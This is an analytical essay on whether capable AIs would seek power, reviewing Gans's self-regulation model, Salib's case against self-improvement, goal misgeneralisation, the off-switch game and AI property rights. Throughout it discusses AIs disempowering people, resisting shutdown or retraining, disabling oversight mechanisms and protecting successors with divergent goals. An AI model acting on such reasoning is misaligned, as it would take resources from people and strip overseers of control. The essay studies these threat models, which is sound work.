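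They reply that such training can also produce planning inside the network. Because planning helps with so many tasks, they expect any AI far more capable than people to be able to plan. Such an AI could work out that power would be useful. An AI that can't plan might still seek power out of habit, if gathering resources or avoiding interference had helped it during training.

This seems right about the superintelligence in Bostrom's story, which has to invent new ways of making paperclips and could hardly do so without planning, but it is less convincing for narrower systems. Noticing is also the easiest condition in the argument to meet. The AI would still have to act on what it noticed, and most people who notice that stealing would make them richer don't steal.

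### At other people's expense

Thorstad says that although money would help him with many of his goals, he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want some money and influence, but few would do serious harm to get a great deal of either, and most find ruling the world unappealing. An AI that disempowered humanity would have to give very little weight to what happened to people, or so much weight to its own goal that it outweighed everything else.

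The paperclip AI is like this because Bostrom described it that way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an example with a better goal, in which someone asks a superintelligent AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The AI gives everyone tumours so that it can test millions of drugs at once. Thorstad put a similar case to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which refused to infect anyone and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that modern AIs understand that such requests come with unstated limits. The refusal is good evidence that the model understood the limits, but weaker evidence of what an AI would do during a long, high-stakes task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite tests in which AI systems tried to disable the mechanisms people used to oversee them.

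An AI with few scruples might still want only a moderate amount of power. Sharadin (2024) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the case for dangerous power-seeking needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain it, the account he considers best compares each course of action with the alternatives. On this account, seizing extreme power doesn't generally promote a goal better than acquiring a modest amount. Seizing extreme power also has drawbacks, and working directly on the goal may be more effective than seeking either amount of power.

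Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that disempowering people would take a vastly superior AI very little effort, and that an AI able to do many things at once could seek power while working directly on its goal. Their answer depends on how superior the AI is. If people can fight back, the drawbacks of seeking power that Sharadin has in mind could be decisive.

Power for one agent doesn't always mean less for another, either. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. If they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one person can get what she wants only if the others can't stop her. Power in Gans's jungle always involves this kind of conflict, because there is a single stock of resources and whatever the AI takes, someone else loses.

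An AI might also dislike seeking power, regardless of what it could gain. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an AI's preferences, such a dislike is no more likely than a liking for power, so the possibility shouldn't change our overall prediction much. This reasoning doesn't apply to developers, who can try to train an AI to dislike seeking power. Gans considers what happens if they fail.

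## Whether improving an AI means creating a new one

An AI that would benefit from power still has to become able to get it. Gans's reason for thinking that it will hold back rests on two assumptions in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* about how AIs improve:

- **A1:** An AI can improve itself only by putting other AIs to work, each with a targeted goal.
- **A2:** "Improving power requires power accumulation capabilities."

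A1 rules out an AI that gets better on its own, and A2 rules out one that becomes powerful as a side effect of getting better at something else. If both hold, an AI that wants more power has to switch on another AI whose job is to acquire power.

A2 is nearly a truism if it means only that an AI needs some means of taking things. A lock-picking program is one such means, but it has no goals that could conflict with its owner's. The danger to the maker comes from A1, under which an AI with a goal of its own gets the capability. If A2 means that ordinary learning never brings power, it is doubtful. An AI that gets better at writing software for its factory probably also gets better at finding flaws in other people's software.

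### The case for specialists

Gans supports A1 by citing Charles Babbage, a designer of mechanical computers, who proposed in 1832 that people should divide mental labour as they divide manual labour. Gans also cites Herbert Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* and Joel Sobel's *How to Count to One Thousand* for more detailed reasons to split a mental task into parts and give each part to an independent system with a clear sub-goal.

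This supports the claim that specialists do better, but A1 is the stronger claim that nothing else works at all. Gans acknowledges the difference, writing that an AI can become more creative and accumulate power by itself, that specialisation is the superior path, and that it is the only path "under the assumption".

The gap matters because an AI that is afraid of specialists could accept slower progress. In the earlier example of cheap power, people hold 100 units and reaching rank y costs 30y². Suppose that is the cost with a specialist's help, and that working alone doubles it to 60y². An AI working alone then reaches a rank of about 0.83, takes 83 units, spends half of them on power and nets about 42. That is less than the 70 it would net with a specialist, but much better than nothing. If working alone raised the cost by only half, the AI would still take all 100 units.

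The advantage of specialists may also be smaller for AIs than for people. Someone who trains as a surgeon has little time left to train as an engineer, but one AI system can learn both. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, observes that OpenAI's GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 at many tasks and worse at few or none, and that the same was true of GPT-4 over GPT-3. But he also mentions chess engines and protein-folding programs, which quickly surpassed people in their fields without any general ability. Salib calls the assumptions in Gans's paper strong and contestable, and suggests that this may be why it started so little debate.

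### A separate helper or a rewritten self

In his 2018 column, Gans gives a different reason for A1. He writes that computer scientists believe self-improvement will be recursive, so an AI has to rewrite its code and become a new AI. This doesn't follow, because recursion means only that each round of improvement helps with the next. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that the work could be spread across AI agents, people, automated tests and computing equipment, without any single AI rewriting itself.

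The idea of an AI that rewrites itself goes back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI". The technology magazine Stuff says a seed AI would not be very powerful at first, but could read its own source code and use it to produce better versions of itself.

In Gans's paper, the initial AI switches on a separate AI to accumulate power, so there are two agents and one can rob the other. In his column, the initial AI rewrites itself. The successor already has the factory and the metal, so the initial AI can lose only its goal. But if the rewritten AI keeps the goal of making paperclips, as Gans supposes, it will use its new power to make them, and the initial AI has every reason to go ahead.

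Gans's argument therefore works only if the sub-goal displaces the goal it was supposed to serve. This is easy to imagine with a separate helper. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that wants to save the world and creates a sub-agent that only tries to make money. The sub-agent may then suggest plans that look profitable but would destroy the world. It is harder to see why a single AI that wanted power to make paperclips would forget what the power was for, unless the rewriting had damaged its goal.

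However, if rewriting can damage an AI's goals, it can do so whatever the purpose of the rewriting. A separate research AI is safe for its maker because the maker can withhold resources from it. An AI that rewrites itself into a better researcher can't withhold anything from the result, which controls the factory from the start. It should be about as wary of becoming a researcher as of becoming a fighter. The column's version of A1 therefore counts against Gans's own conclusion, that the AI will improve its research but not its power, and supports Salib's, that it will avoid improving itself at all.

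### Whether the rewritten AI is someone else

Salib sets aside the philosophical question of whether an improved AI is still the same AI. What matters to the initial AI is whether the result will pursue its present goals. If it won't, the initial AI has the same reason not to become it as not to build it.

Demski and Garrabrant reach a similar view by comparing two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from the outside and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same material as everything else in it. She can improve herself, but she has to consider whether the improved Emmy will still want what she wants now. For an agent like Emmy, they write, the future self "is not privileged; it is just another part of the environment". They see no deep difference between building a successor that shares your goals and making sure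 your own goals stay the same.

So an AI can't assume that a change is safe just because the result will still be itself. But this reasoning also makes A1 less useful, because every AI that keeps running has a future self. A paperclip AI that only learns from a day's work in the factory faces a mild form of the same problem, which it could avoid only by switching itself off or never learning anything. If it accepts that much risk, its choice about any further improvement depends on how likely the change is to alter its goals, not on whether the result counts as a new agent.

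Demski and Garrabrant do recognise a difference of degree. They write that an agent faces the problem of instilling the right values more directly when it builds another agent than when it relies on its future self. This seems right, since an AI that reads a book about metallurgy already has goals, while a newly built AI has to acquire them.

### Seven ways to improve

An AI could become more capable in at least seven ways, and most of them don't fit A1 very well.

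| Way of improving | Does a new agent with its own goals result? | Can the initial AI undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Yes | Yes, while it can still switch the new model off |
| Further training | No separate agent, but the goals may change | Only if the changed AI cooperates or something else can overrule it |
| Editing its own code or weights | The same as for further training | The same as for further training |
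| Running copies | Yes, usually with the same goals | Yes, if the copies accept deletion |
| Adding hardware | No | Yes |
| Gathering knowledge | No | Mostly, if it stores the knowledge separately |
| Building narrow tools | No, if the tools stay narrow | Yes |

Training a new model fits A1 best. The new model acquires its goals during training, and the initial AI continues to exist alongside it, as in Gans's paper.

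Further training adjusts an existing model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Salib treats the result much like a new model, because its goals could shift along with its abilities. Editing the weights directly would be more precise if the AI knew which ones to leave alone. But Salib says a trained network's goals are spread chaotically across billions of weights, in a form that nobody could read when he wrote. According to *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, AIs may become able to do such editing in future. The article predicts that they will improve themselves once they can, since being smarter helps with almost any goal.

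An AI could save its old weights before either change, but the changed AI might not want to load them again. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing AI alignment, suggested that an AI could improve itself in small steps and revert any that went badly. Salib, who posts there as petersalib, answered that a successor with different goals would not want to revert, because it would want to preserve those goals. If an AI had come to care about staples, for example, it would regard the backup as a threat to staple production.

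The initial AI might avoid this by leaving an unchanged copy of itself in charge of the backup. The copy could test the changed AI in isolation and hand over the factory only if it passed. But tests miss some changes. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of altering the goal unnoticed, the chance that at least one of 100 steps does so is about 63 per cent.

Running copies of an AI requires no new training. An exact copy has the same goals as the original, but Salib warns that making one may still not serve the original's goals. If an AI's goal is to maximise the amount of metal that it bends itself, a copy with the same kind of goal is a competitor. He thinks such self-centred goals are likely to be the default, because training usually rewards a system for what it does and not for what happens elsewhere. He adds that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave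 in ways that diverge from their members' goals.

Even a competing copy is less dangerous to its maker than Gans's power-accumulation AI. Gans counts a new AI as a control problem only if it is stronger than the AI that switched it on, and an exact copy is equally strong. A thousand copies together might overpower the original, but his model doesn't allow coalitions. The original could also set its copies to delete themselves after each task, although a copy with an unfinished goal might try to prevent this.

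Salib concedes that adding hardware is relatively limited and low-risk. His main reservation is that people might notice, since the AI might have to build something like a semiconductor factory. It might instead rent computers, which would be much less conspicuous. He also suggests that a large gain in speed could produce new goals, and borrows Bostrom's example of a sped-up simulation of a human brain. At a thousand times normal speed, one day would feel like almost three years, and dealing with ordinary people would be maddeningly slow. The simulated person would surely act differently, but this might be because different methods now suited the same goals, so the example doesn't show that speed would change what someone ultimately cares about.

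New knowledge usually changes an AI's methods but not its goals. If the AI learns that a certain alloy bends more easily, it will use that alloy. Demski and Garrabrant mention an exception, which they call an ontological crisis. An agent may discover that its goal relies on a mistaken picture of the world, and must then decide what the goal means in the real world. For example, an AI told to protect people's souls would have to decide what to do if it concluded that there were none. The AI can delete its notes on alloys, but it could hardly undo this kind of discovery, and might not want to.

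A narrow tool, such as a program that schedules deliveries, need not have any goal that outlasts its task. It might satisfy the wording of A1 if we count it as an AI with a targeted goal, but it poses no threat to its maker. Keeping it narrow is difficult, however. Demski and Garrabrant warn that an agent can accidentally create competing agents when it runs a powerful search for anything that solves a problem, because the search may turn up something that pursues its own aim.

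### Gains that need no successor

Several readers of Salib's argument, including the computer engineer Wei Dai, objected that an AI could gain a great deal without taking the kind of step he describes. One listed better knowledge of the world, more copies, better processors and narrow AIs that work as extensions of the main one. Another argued that safe improvements could come first. An AI that added a calculator and a search engine to its own thinking might become clever enough to check whether a deeper change was safe.

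In his replies as petersalib, Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, though he thought it hard to be certain which. He expected these less risky improvements to be less likely than more aggressive changes to transform what an AI can do. He said they are not the changes people usually worry about when they warn that AI could threaten humanity.

His point about size is plausible for any single AI, because an AI that runs faster makes the same mistakes sooner. But the total gain could be very large. If an AI runs a thousand copies of itself at ten times its normal speed, the copies do about 27 years of its normal work every day. Extra workers don't help with some problems, but they seem likely to help with planning, persuasion and software.

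Gans's model doesn't require a transformation either. In the example where power takes few resources to gain, the AI reaches the top in small steps, each of which provides the resources for the next. Modest gains in ability are enough if this holds at every stage. They would not be enough if the AI had to make one large jump in ability before it could take anything, and in that case Salib's reply is much stronger.

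Salib's point about which changes people worry about is weaker. In the same discussion, he suggested that "self-improvement" should probably mean improvements that could plausibly cause unplanned changes in an AI's goals. With that definition, it is hardly surprising that an AI would be reluctant to improve itself. But the definition leaves out copies and faster computers, and people have reason to worry about anything that would let an AI overpower them, whether or not it counts as self-improvement.

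### How much of A1 survives

Developers in 2026 combine most of the seven methods. They train new models and train existing ones further, run many copies at once, buy more hardware, and connect their models to search engines and other software. Editing weights directly contributes little to making models more capable. People still decide when to train a new model, though AI systems do a growing share of the work.

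Sienicki and Sienicki discuss two systems that help with research. The AI Scientist (2024) came up with research ideas, wrote code, ran experiments and drafted papers. AlphaEvolve (2025) combined a language model's proposals with automated search and testing to find better algorithms, including some for infrastructure used in AI development. Neither had to rewrite itself or start a rival system, and people supplied the objectives and equipment. Sienicki and Sienicki regard both as evidence that AI can usefully assist research, but not that it can keep improving itself on its own.

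A1 is too strong as Gans words it, because an AI can become more capable through copies, hardware, knowledge and tools without creating an agent whose goals differ from its own. Gans accepts in his column that Bostrom's catastrophe is possible if AIs can "just do it", and these methods seem to let them do so.

A weaker version of A1 is more defensible. Large gains in general ability, like those from GPT-2 to GPT-4, have come from training, and an AI can't be sure what goals training will produce. This uncertainty applies equally to a new model and to a retrained version of the initial AI, so it doesn't matter which of them counts as a new agent. The uncertainty gives an AI a reason to hesitate before taking part in training, but no comparable reason to refuse a faster computer. Whether that hesitation protects people depends on how much power the AI could gain without training. If enough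 copies and hardware would let it overpower everyone, Proposition 2 would apply and it wouldn't need a successor.

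## Why the AI would build a researcher but not a power-seeker

Gans's main result is that if A1 and A2 hold, an AI with an ordinary goal will not create the helper it would need to gain power. He defines the control problem so that it applies to any maker, then considers the case where the maker is an AI.

### Three conditions for a control problem

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, an agent who can switch on an AI has a control problem if three things are true:

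1. The agent and the AI have different interests.
2. The AI wants more resources than the agent and everyone equally strong or weaker hold between them.
3. The AI is stronger than the agent.

An agent who switches on the AI under these conditions ends up with nothing in the jungle equilibrium.

"Interests" here cover who gets which resources, so two AIs that each want all the steel for themselves have different interests.

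The earlier example, in which people hold 100 units spread evenly, illustrates the second condition. If the maker is at rank 0.3, she and the people below her hold 30 units. An AI that wants only 20 units can take them all from people weaker than she is, but one that wants 50 will take everything those people have and then rob her too. This assumes that the AI robs the weakest first, as it must while its power is still growing. An AI that already outranked everyone could rob people in any order, so it might rob its maker even if it wanted little.

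All three conditions hold in Bostrom's story. The person who switches on the paperclip AI cares about things besides paperclips, the AI can use everything on Earth, and it becomes strong enough to take it.

### When interests coincide

The paperclip AI in Bostrom's story would disable its off-switch. But *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that would leave the switch alone. The robot wants whatever its human wants, but isn't sure what that is. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off.

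Suppose the robot is deciding whether to clear out its owner's attic. It considers it equally likely that she would be glad of the space, making the clearing worth 4 to her, or that she wants to keep what is there, making it worth −2. Clearing the attic at once is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for her decision, she lets it go ahead in the first case and stops it in the second, which is worth 2 on average. The robot therefore prefers to wait, because her decision shows whether she wants the attic cleared.

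Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. A robot that is certain of the answer gains nothing by asking, and it has a reason not to ask if the human might choose wrongly. Even an uncertain robot, like the one in the attic example, serves its owner better by going ahead without her if she chooses wrongly more than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

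Gans answers that there is no control problem in this game because the first condition fails. This seems right. A paperclip AI learns nothing about how to make paperclips from its owner's wishes. If the attic contains enough metal for four paperclips, clearing it at once yields four, while waiting for an owner who may refuse yields two on average. The paperclip AI would be safe from its own helper if the helper had only its maker's goal, but the AI would first have to find a way to pass that goal on.

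### Proposition 3

Proposition 3 states that if A1 and A2 hold, no AI will switch on a power-accumulation AI unless it is one itself. Gans has in mind a superintelligent AI, by which he means one that understands how to improve itself and everything that would follow from doing so. His proof goes like this:

1. The paperclip AI has no power, so its strength is 0.
2. A power-accumulation AI values only the power it accumulates, so it spends all its resources on gaining more.
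3. Any power at all makes it stronger than the paperclip AI, so it can take whatever the paperclip AI holds.
4. It gives nothing back. Forcing it to hand over any resources it did not use for gaining power would not help, because it would use them all.
5. The paperclip AI would make no paperclips with this helper and some without it, so it does not switch the helper on.

Suppose a factory owner gives the paperclip AI 10 units of metal, and each unit makes one paperclip. With no helper, the AI makes 10 paperclips. If it switches on a power-accumulation AI, it loses all the metal and makes none. A research AI uses 2 units but finds a way to make two paperclips from each unit, so the remaining 8 units yield 16. The paperclip AI therefore builds the researcher.

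A helper can easily rob a maker that has no power, so for this case the proof does not need Proposition 2, which gives conditions for an AI to take everything. Gans uses those conditions only when the maker already has some power, since a helper that will eventually take everything will also take what its maker has.

The table applies the three conditions to each pair.

| Maker and AI | Different interests? | Large enough appetite? | AI stronger than its maker? | Control problem? |
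|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and paperclip AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it gains power | Yes, if it gains power |
| Paperclip AI and research AI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Paperclip AI and power-accumulation AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person and off-switch robot | No | Possibly | Possibly | No |

The research AI fails only the third condition. It would rather do research than make paperclips, and it could use all 10 units. Even a small appetite for resources would be enough here, because nobody is weaker than the paperclip AI, so the helper has no one else to take resources from first. But the research AI has no power, so the paperclip AI can refuse to give it more than 2 units.

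If this reason keeps the paperclip AI from seeking power, it stays weaker than the person who switched it on. Gans concludes that this person will know the AI can remain under control.

The research AI might still switch on a power-accumulation AI of its own. Gans rules this out by applying Proposition 3 again, since the research AI would lose its resources too. But this assumes that the research AI foresees the danger, and an AI that specializes in turning wood into metal might know nothing about control problems. The paperclip AI would have to teach the research AI about them or monitor what the research AI builds.

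A research AI could also find the better method but refuse to hand it over until it gets more metal for further research. The paperclip AI has 8 units left, which would make 8 paperclips without the method, so it gains by giving up anything up to 4 units. If it gives up more than 3, however, it makes fewer than the 10 paperclips it could have made with no helper. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and an AI that expected one might not build the researcher at all. But the most it can lose is the 2 units it gave up at the start, whereas a power-accumulation AI would take everything.

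### Power as an end or as a means

The proof depends heavily on its second step, in which the helper wants power for its own sake. In his column, Gans treats power only as a sub-goal. These two kinds of AI would behave very differently, even with the same abilities.

In the earlier example where power is easy to gain, reaching rank y takes 30y² units. An AI that wants power only as a means to paperclips reaches the top rank with 70 units left to make them. An AI that wants power for its own sake has no use for paperclips, so it uses those 70 units to gain more power, reaching a strength of about 1.8, far above the strongest person.

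The difference matters even more to people when gaining power takes more resources. At a cost of 80y², the paperclip-minded AI stops at rank 0.625, because robbing anyone stronger would use more resources than it brought in. An AI that wants power for its own sake accepts that loss. It reaches the top by spending 80 of the 100 units it takes, then spends the other 20 on rising further. The strongest 37.5 per cent of people therefore lose property that the paperclip-minded AI would have left them.

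Proposition 3 therefore shows that a paperclip AI would be foolish to build a helper that wants power for its own sake. This is hardly surprising, since the AI would have no reason to give its helper that goal if it could choose a better one. A more natural choice would be a helper that gains power, collects resources and hands them over. Gans argues later in the paper that this helper would still come into conflict with its maker, because it could never be sure that its work was finished. That argument is not part of the proof of Proposition 3.

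### What a powerless AI can keep

The proof also assumes that the paperclip AI has something to lose. In the example, it starts with 10 units of metal and no power, but anyone in a jungle can rob an agent with no power. Houba and colleagues explain that under Piccione and Rubinstein's original assumptions, who holds what at the start doesn't affect the outcome. The robbery stops only when the stronger agents are satisfied or have everything, and the starting holdings affect only whom they rob. If people have any use for metal, they will take the AI's 10 units before it makes any paperclips.

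The AI would then make no paperclips whether it built a researcher, a power-seeker or nothing. Step 5 of the proof, which compares making some paperclips with making none, would no longer give the AI a reason to leave a power-seeker switched off. Even a tiny chance that the power-seeker would share its gains would be a reason to switch it on.

Gans's argument therefore depends on people leaving the AI its metal. This is plausible in practice, because the factory owner supplied the metal to get paperclips and the law discourages anyone else from stealing it. But the jungle model includes neither the owner's restraint nor the law, so Gans in effect assumes that people respect the AI's holdings and that the helper does not.

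If the law protects the metal from thieves, it should also protect it from a new AI with very little power. The power-accumulation AI would have to become stronger than the people who enforce the law before it could keep what it stole. It does in both examples above because it spends everything on power, but it might fail if gaining power took a lot of resources at the start or if people joined forces against it. The claim that the helper only needs to be more powerful than its maker is therefore true in a pure jungle, where the maker couldn't keep its metal anyway, but less clear where the law protects the metal.

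The AI's restraint also depends on what it expects people to do. If it expects its owner to switch it off and take back the metal, behaving well will not let it make any more paperclips. Gans's argument works best for an AI that expects to keep using its resources.

### Research that brings power

Gans writes that research AIs "will not directly accumulate power", but he also describes gaining power as a kind of research. The difference between his research AI and his power-seeking AI therefore depends on what each one studies, and many subjects are useful to both.

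The paperclip AI might ask a helper to study persuasion so that the AI can get better prices from its steel suppliers. The helper may learn some harmless things, such as how to explain a deal that benefits both sides. But the same skill could help it talk suppliers into deals that ruin them. Piccione and Rubinstein count persuasion as a form of power, so a helper that becomes very persuasive has gained power, although nobody gave it that goal.

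Computer security research has a similar problem. A helper that protects the factory's computers has to look for flaws in their software, and other companies probably run the same software. Until those companies fix the flaws, anyone with the helper's list of them knows how to break into their systems.

Chip design could lower the cost of acquiring power, though it looks safer because a faster chip takes nothing from anyone. If better chips halved the cost of power in the expensive example, from 80y² to 40y², an AI that had stopped at rank 0.625 would continue to the top rank. Under A1 and A2, however, the paperclip AI could take advantage of this only by building a power-accumulation AI, which would still be too risky for it, so Gans's conclusion holds in this case.

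Gans's argument is weaker for research on persuasion and security, where the findings themselves can be used to take things. If the helper keeps them, it becomes stronger than its maker. The paperclip AI would foresee this and not build the helper, so its caution would extend to a good deal of ordinary research. That would bring Gans closer to Salib's view.

If the helper hands over its findings, the paperclip AI becomes powerful without building an AI that seeks power. The helper poses no threat to it, and people are again in the situation Proposition 2 describes. A2 excludes this case only if it is read as saying that ordinary learning never brings power, and that reading is doubtful.

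Gans's example of research is turning wood into a substitute for metal. This gives an AI no obvious way to take anything, but it does give the AI a reason to take forests.

### Trade and property

Gans's conclusion that "humans cannot be made worse off" by a powerless paperclip AI is too strong, because even fair trade can harm people who take no part in it, like the builder who had to pay more for steel. The owner of a rival paperclip factory could also go bankrupt if the AI sells paperclips for less, although customers may gain more than the owner loses.

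Like the stronger agent in the example by Houba and Luttens, people dealing with a powerless AI could use their strength to get most of the gains from trade, in this case by threatening to take the AI's metal. This might suit them in the short run, but it would leave the AI with less to lose.

Gans ends the paper by connecting his result with proposals to bar AIs from owning property. It had been unclear how anyone could enforce property rules against a superintelligence. Gans suggests that AIs might follow the rules without being forced to, because they could gain more from the rules' protection than from breaking them.

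American lawmakers have since introduced bills of this kind. In March 2026, a Missouri Senate committee heard testimony on a bill that would declare AI nonsentient and bar it from owning property or managing a company, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). An Oklahoma bill would deny AI legal personhood, and Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) lists five other states where lawmakers have proposed or passed similar legislation. The aims of the two bills have little to do with whether an AI would seek power. The Oklahoma sponsor wants to stop companies from blaming their AI systems for accidents, and the Missouri bill would make owners or users responsible for harm.

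A ban on AI ownership doesn't fit Gans's suggestion very well. A paperclip AI does benefit from property law in general, which protects the metal it works with by discouraging theft. But it gains nothing from a rule that it can't own anything, because the metal then belongs to the factory owner, who can take it back at any time.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for giving AIs property rights instead. They consider AIs that are about as capable as people and have somewhat different goals from the companies that own them. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, so it will want to switch off or reprogram the first. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act against it sooner. They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking,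 whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening the AI with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects people to switch it off.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. People and AIs could then make many small trades that benefit both sides, and neither would want to destroy a partner it expected to go on trading with. They think a right not to be switched off would not be enough by itself, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable. They acknowledge that conflict could still break out in many ways. Their proposal also relies on people continuing to have something that AIs want to buy.

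They are concerned with conflict between AIs and people, but their proposal would also affect the choice in Gans's model. If the paperclip AI securely owns its 10 units of metal, it has 10 paperclips to lose by switching on a power-accumulation AI. But owning the metal would also remove an obstacle. In an earlier example, an AI with no resources couldn't gain power because it lacked the 5 units needed to start. If A1 and A2 hold, the AI can spend the metal on power only by building a power-accumulation AI, so owning property should make it more cautious. If it can gain power by itself, it can use the metal to try.

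## Whether an AI can pass its goal to its successor

A paperclip AI could safely let a successor seize resources for it if the successor shared its goal. Self-regulation therefore depends on AIs finding it as hard as people do to give another AI the goal they intend.

### Copying the code

One early reader of Gans's column objected that AIs don't have this problem. The reader argued that people would have to turn their moral values into code, which is very hard, while the paperclip AI's goal is already in code and can be copied into its successor. Another reader answered that having code for a goal is different from having it in a module that can be taken out and reused.

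Whether an AI can pass its goal to its successor depends on how the AI works. A traditional chess program scores positions with a formula that is a separate part of the program. A programmer can move that formula into a faster program, which will then play for the same kinds of position. A trained network has no such part. Its makers write a formula, called an objective function, but they use it during training to score the network's behaviour and adjust its weights. The finished network can run without the formula, and whatever goal it has learned is somewhere in the weights. Such an AI could easily copy the formula used to train it, but that formula may not describe the goal the AI learned.

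### A helper that cannot tell when to stop

Gans considers a version of the objection in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. The paperclip AI could tell its helper to gain enough power to take resources and then hand them over. Once the helper has done this, it has no further purpose and should switch itself off. But switching off is irreversible, and the helper can't be certain that it has enough power or that its maker will never need it again. So it stays on and gathers more power, using resources that its maker would have turned into paperclips. By then the helper is stronger than its maker, which can't stop it.

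This is the same reasoning that keeps an AI recounting its million paperclips, and it depends on the helper ignoring the resources its caution uses up. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the maker will need protection again, and that it would then lose 1,000 units of resources if unprotected. Staying on guard saves 1 unit on average, so if it uses up 10, a helper that wants its maker to have as many resources as possible will stop, but one that only wants to be sure it has finished its job will carry on. A far-sighted maker would presumably give its helper the first goal, if it could.

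The maker could also tell the helper when to stop. Gans accepts that an AI that completely trusts someone else's judgement might have no control problem, but he doubts that a powerful AI would trust a weaker one completely. But the robot in the off-switch game defers to its owner because it wants what she wants and thinks she may know better, regardless of how powerful it is. Gans therefore still needs to show that the paperclip AI couldn't build a helper like that robot.

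### Three ways to hand over a goal

Salib asks whether an AI can bind its later self to its original goal, the question Gans left open. He considers several ways an initial AI could set its successor's goal, each closer to full agreement than the last, and argues that none is safe.

The crudest approach is to give the successor a different goal that happens to be useful. For example, a paperclip AI builds a more capable AI to collect the world's steel. When the steel AI begins taking apart the computers that the paperclip AI runs on, the paperclip AI tries to switch it off. But the steel AI has learned to protect itself and destroys the paperclip AI. This resembles Gans's story about a power-accumulation AI, except that nobody told the steel AI to seek power.

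The paperclip AI might instead give its successor a copy of its own objective function. If this function gives an AI credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the successor will be a competitor, as an exact copy would be, but a stronger one.

Salib notes that the conflict disappears if both AIs get credit for every paperclip in the universe. An AI that cared only about the number of paperclips could rewrite the function this way. One that cared about making them itself would have to name itself in the function, so that the successor wanted its maker to make paperclips. Either change looks easy if the AI can read and edit its goal, so the conflict is mainly a problem for an AI that copies its goal carelessly.

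The third possibility is that both AIs share a single objective function, stored in one place and producing one score. They could exist side by side, or the initial AI could retrain itself and become the successor. People can't do anything like this with an AI. But sharing helps only if the AIs care about what the function measures, and Salib argues that they probably don't.

### Learning the wrong goal

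Salib's reason is goal misgeneralisation, the error made by the agent that learned to collect keys for their own sake. In his main example, natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people came to want food and sex. They now know about natural selection and still don't put descendants first. Salib asks how many people would give up the goal of not starving to death in exchange for descendants who were 20 per cent more fertile.

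He imagines a paperclip AI that made its paperclips by bending metal during training, and came to value the bending. The AI uses the programmer's original objective function to train a successor, which discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is faster and comes to value casting. Suppose the initial AI could bend 10 paperclips from its metal, while the successor could cast 30. The original objective function would score the successor three times as high, but the initial AI would give it no credit because none of its metal gets bent. Each AI therefore has a reason to keep metal away from the other.

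The experiment with keys and chests shows how such an error can stay hidden during training. Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key was a good way to earn rewards. The researchers then put the agent in a world with twice as many keys as chests. Half the keys were now useless, but the agent still collected every key before opening the last chest.

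Salib gives three reasons to expect such errors in capable AIs:

- Many goals go along with the intended one during training, so an AI is likely to earn its first rewards by pursuing one of them, and further training then strengthens it.
- A concrete goal is easier to plan for. Someone deciding what to do in the morning can reason about breakfast far more easily than about the number of her descendants.
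- Developers discard AIs that visibly cheat to raise their scores, which works against AIs that care about the score itself.

The initial AI could try to avoid the problem by writing a new function that rewards bending, but it would first have to know that it values bending. Salib thinks it would need to interpret its own weights to find out, which people can't yet do reliably. Watching its own behaviour might not be enough. The key-collecting agent seemed to have the goal of opening chests until the researchers changed the number of keys, and an AI may likewise discover its real goal only in circumstances it has never met. Even if the AI wrote the right function, the successor could also misgeneralise.

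The experiment also suggests a partial remedy. If some of the training worlds had contained more keys than chests, collecting useless keys would have wasted the agent's time. A careful AI could vary its successor's training in the same way, but only for the differences it thought of. Salib is describing AIs that learn through current methods, and he acknowledges that other kinds might have goals that are easier to find.

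### Whether an AI would care

Gans and Salib both assume that the initial AI wants its successor to share its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that this isn't true of every possible AI. The paper describes an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a computer and is rewarded for winning. A bug lets the AI type a command that replaces its goal with one that gives the highest score whatever happens.

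Suppose the AI has ten games left. It expects to win eight if it keeps its goal, but only one if it no longer cares about winning. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would assess the change like this:

| Agent | Expected score if it keeps its goal | Expected score if it changes its goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Change |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
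| Realistic | 8 | 1 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever goal it will have then, so it expects ten perfect scores after the change. The ignorant agent judges by its present goal but overlooks how the change would affect its play. It expects eight wins whether or not it changes its goal, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent also judges by its present goal, but it foresees that it would play badly after the change.

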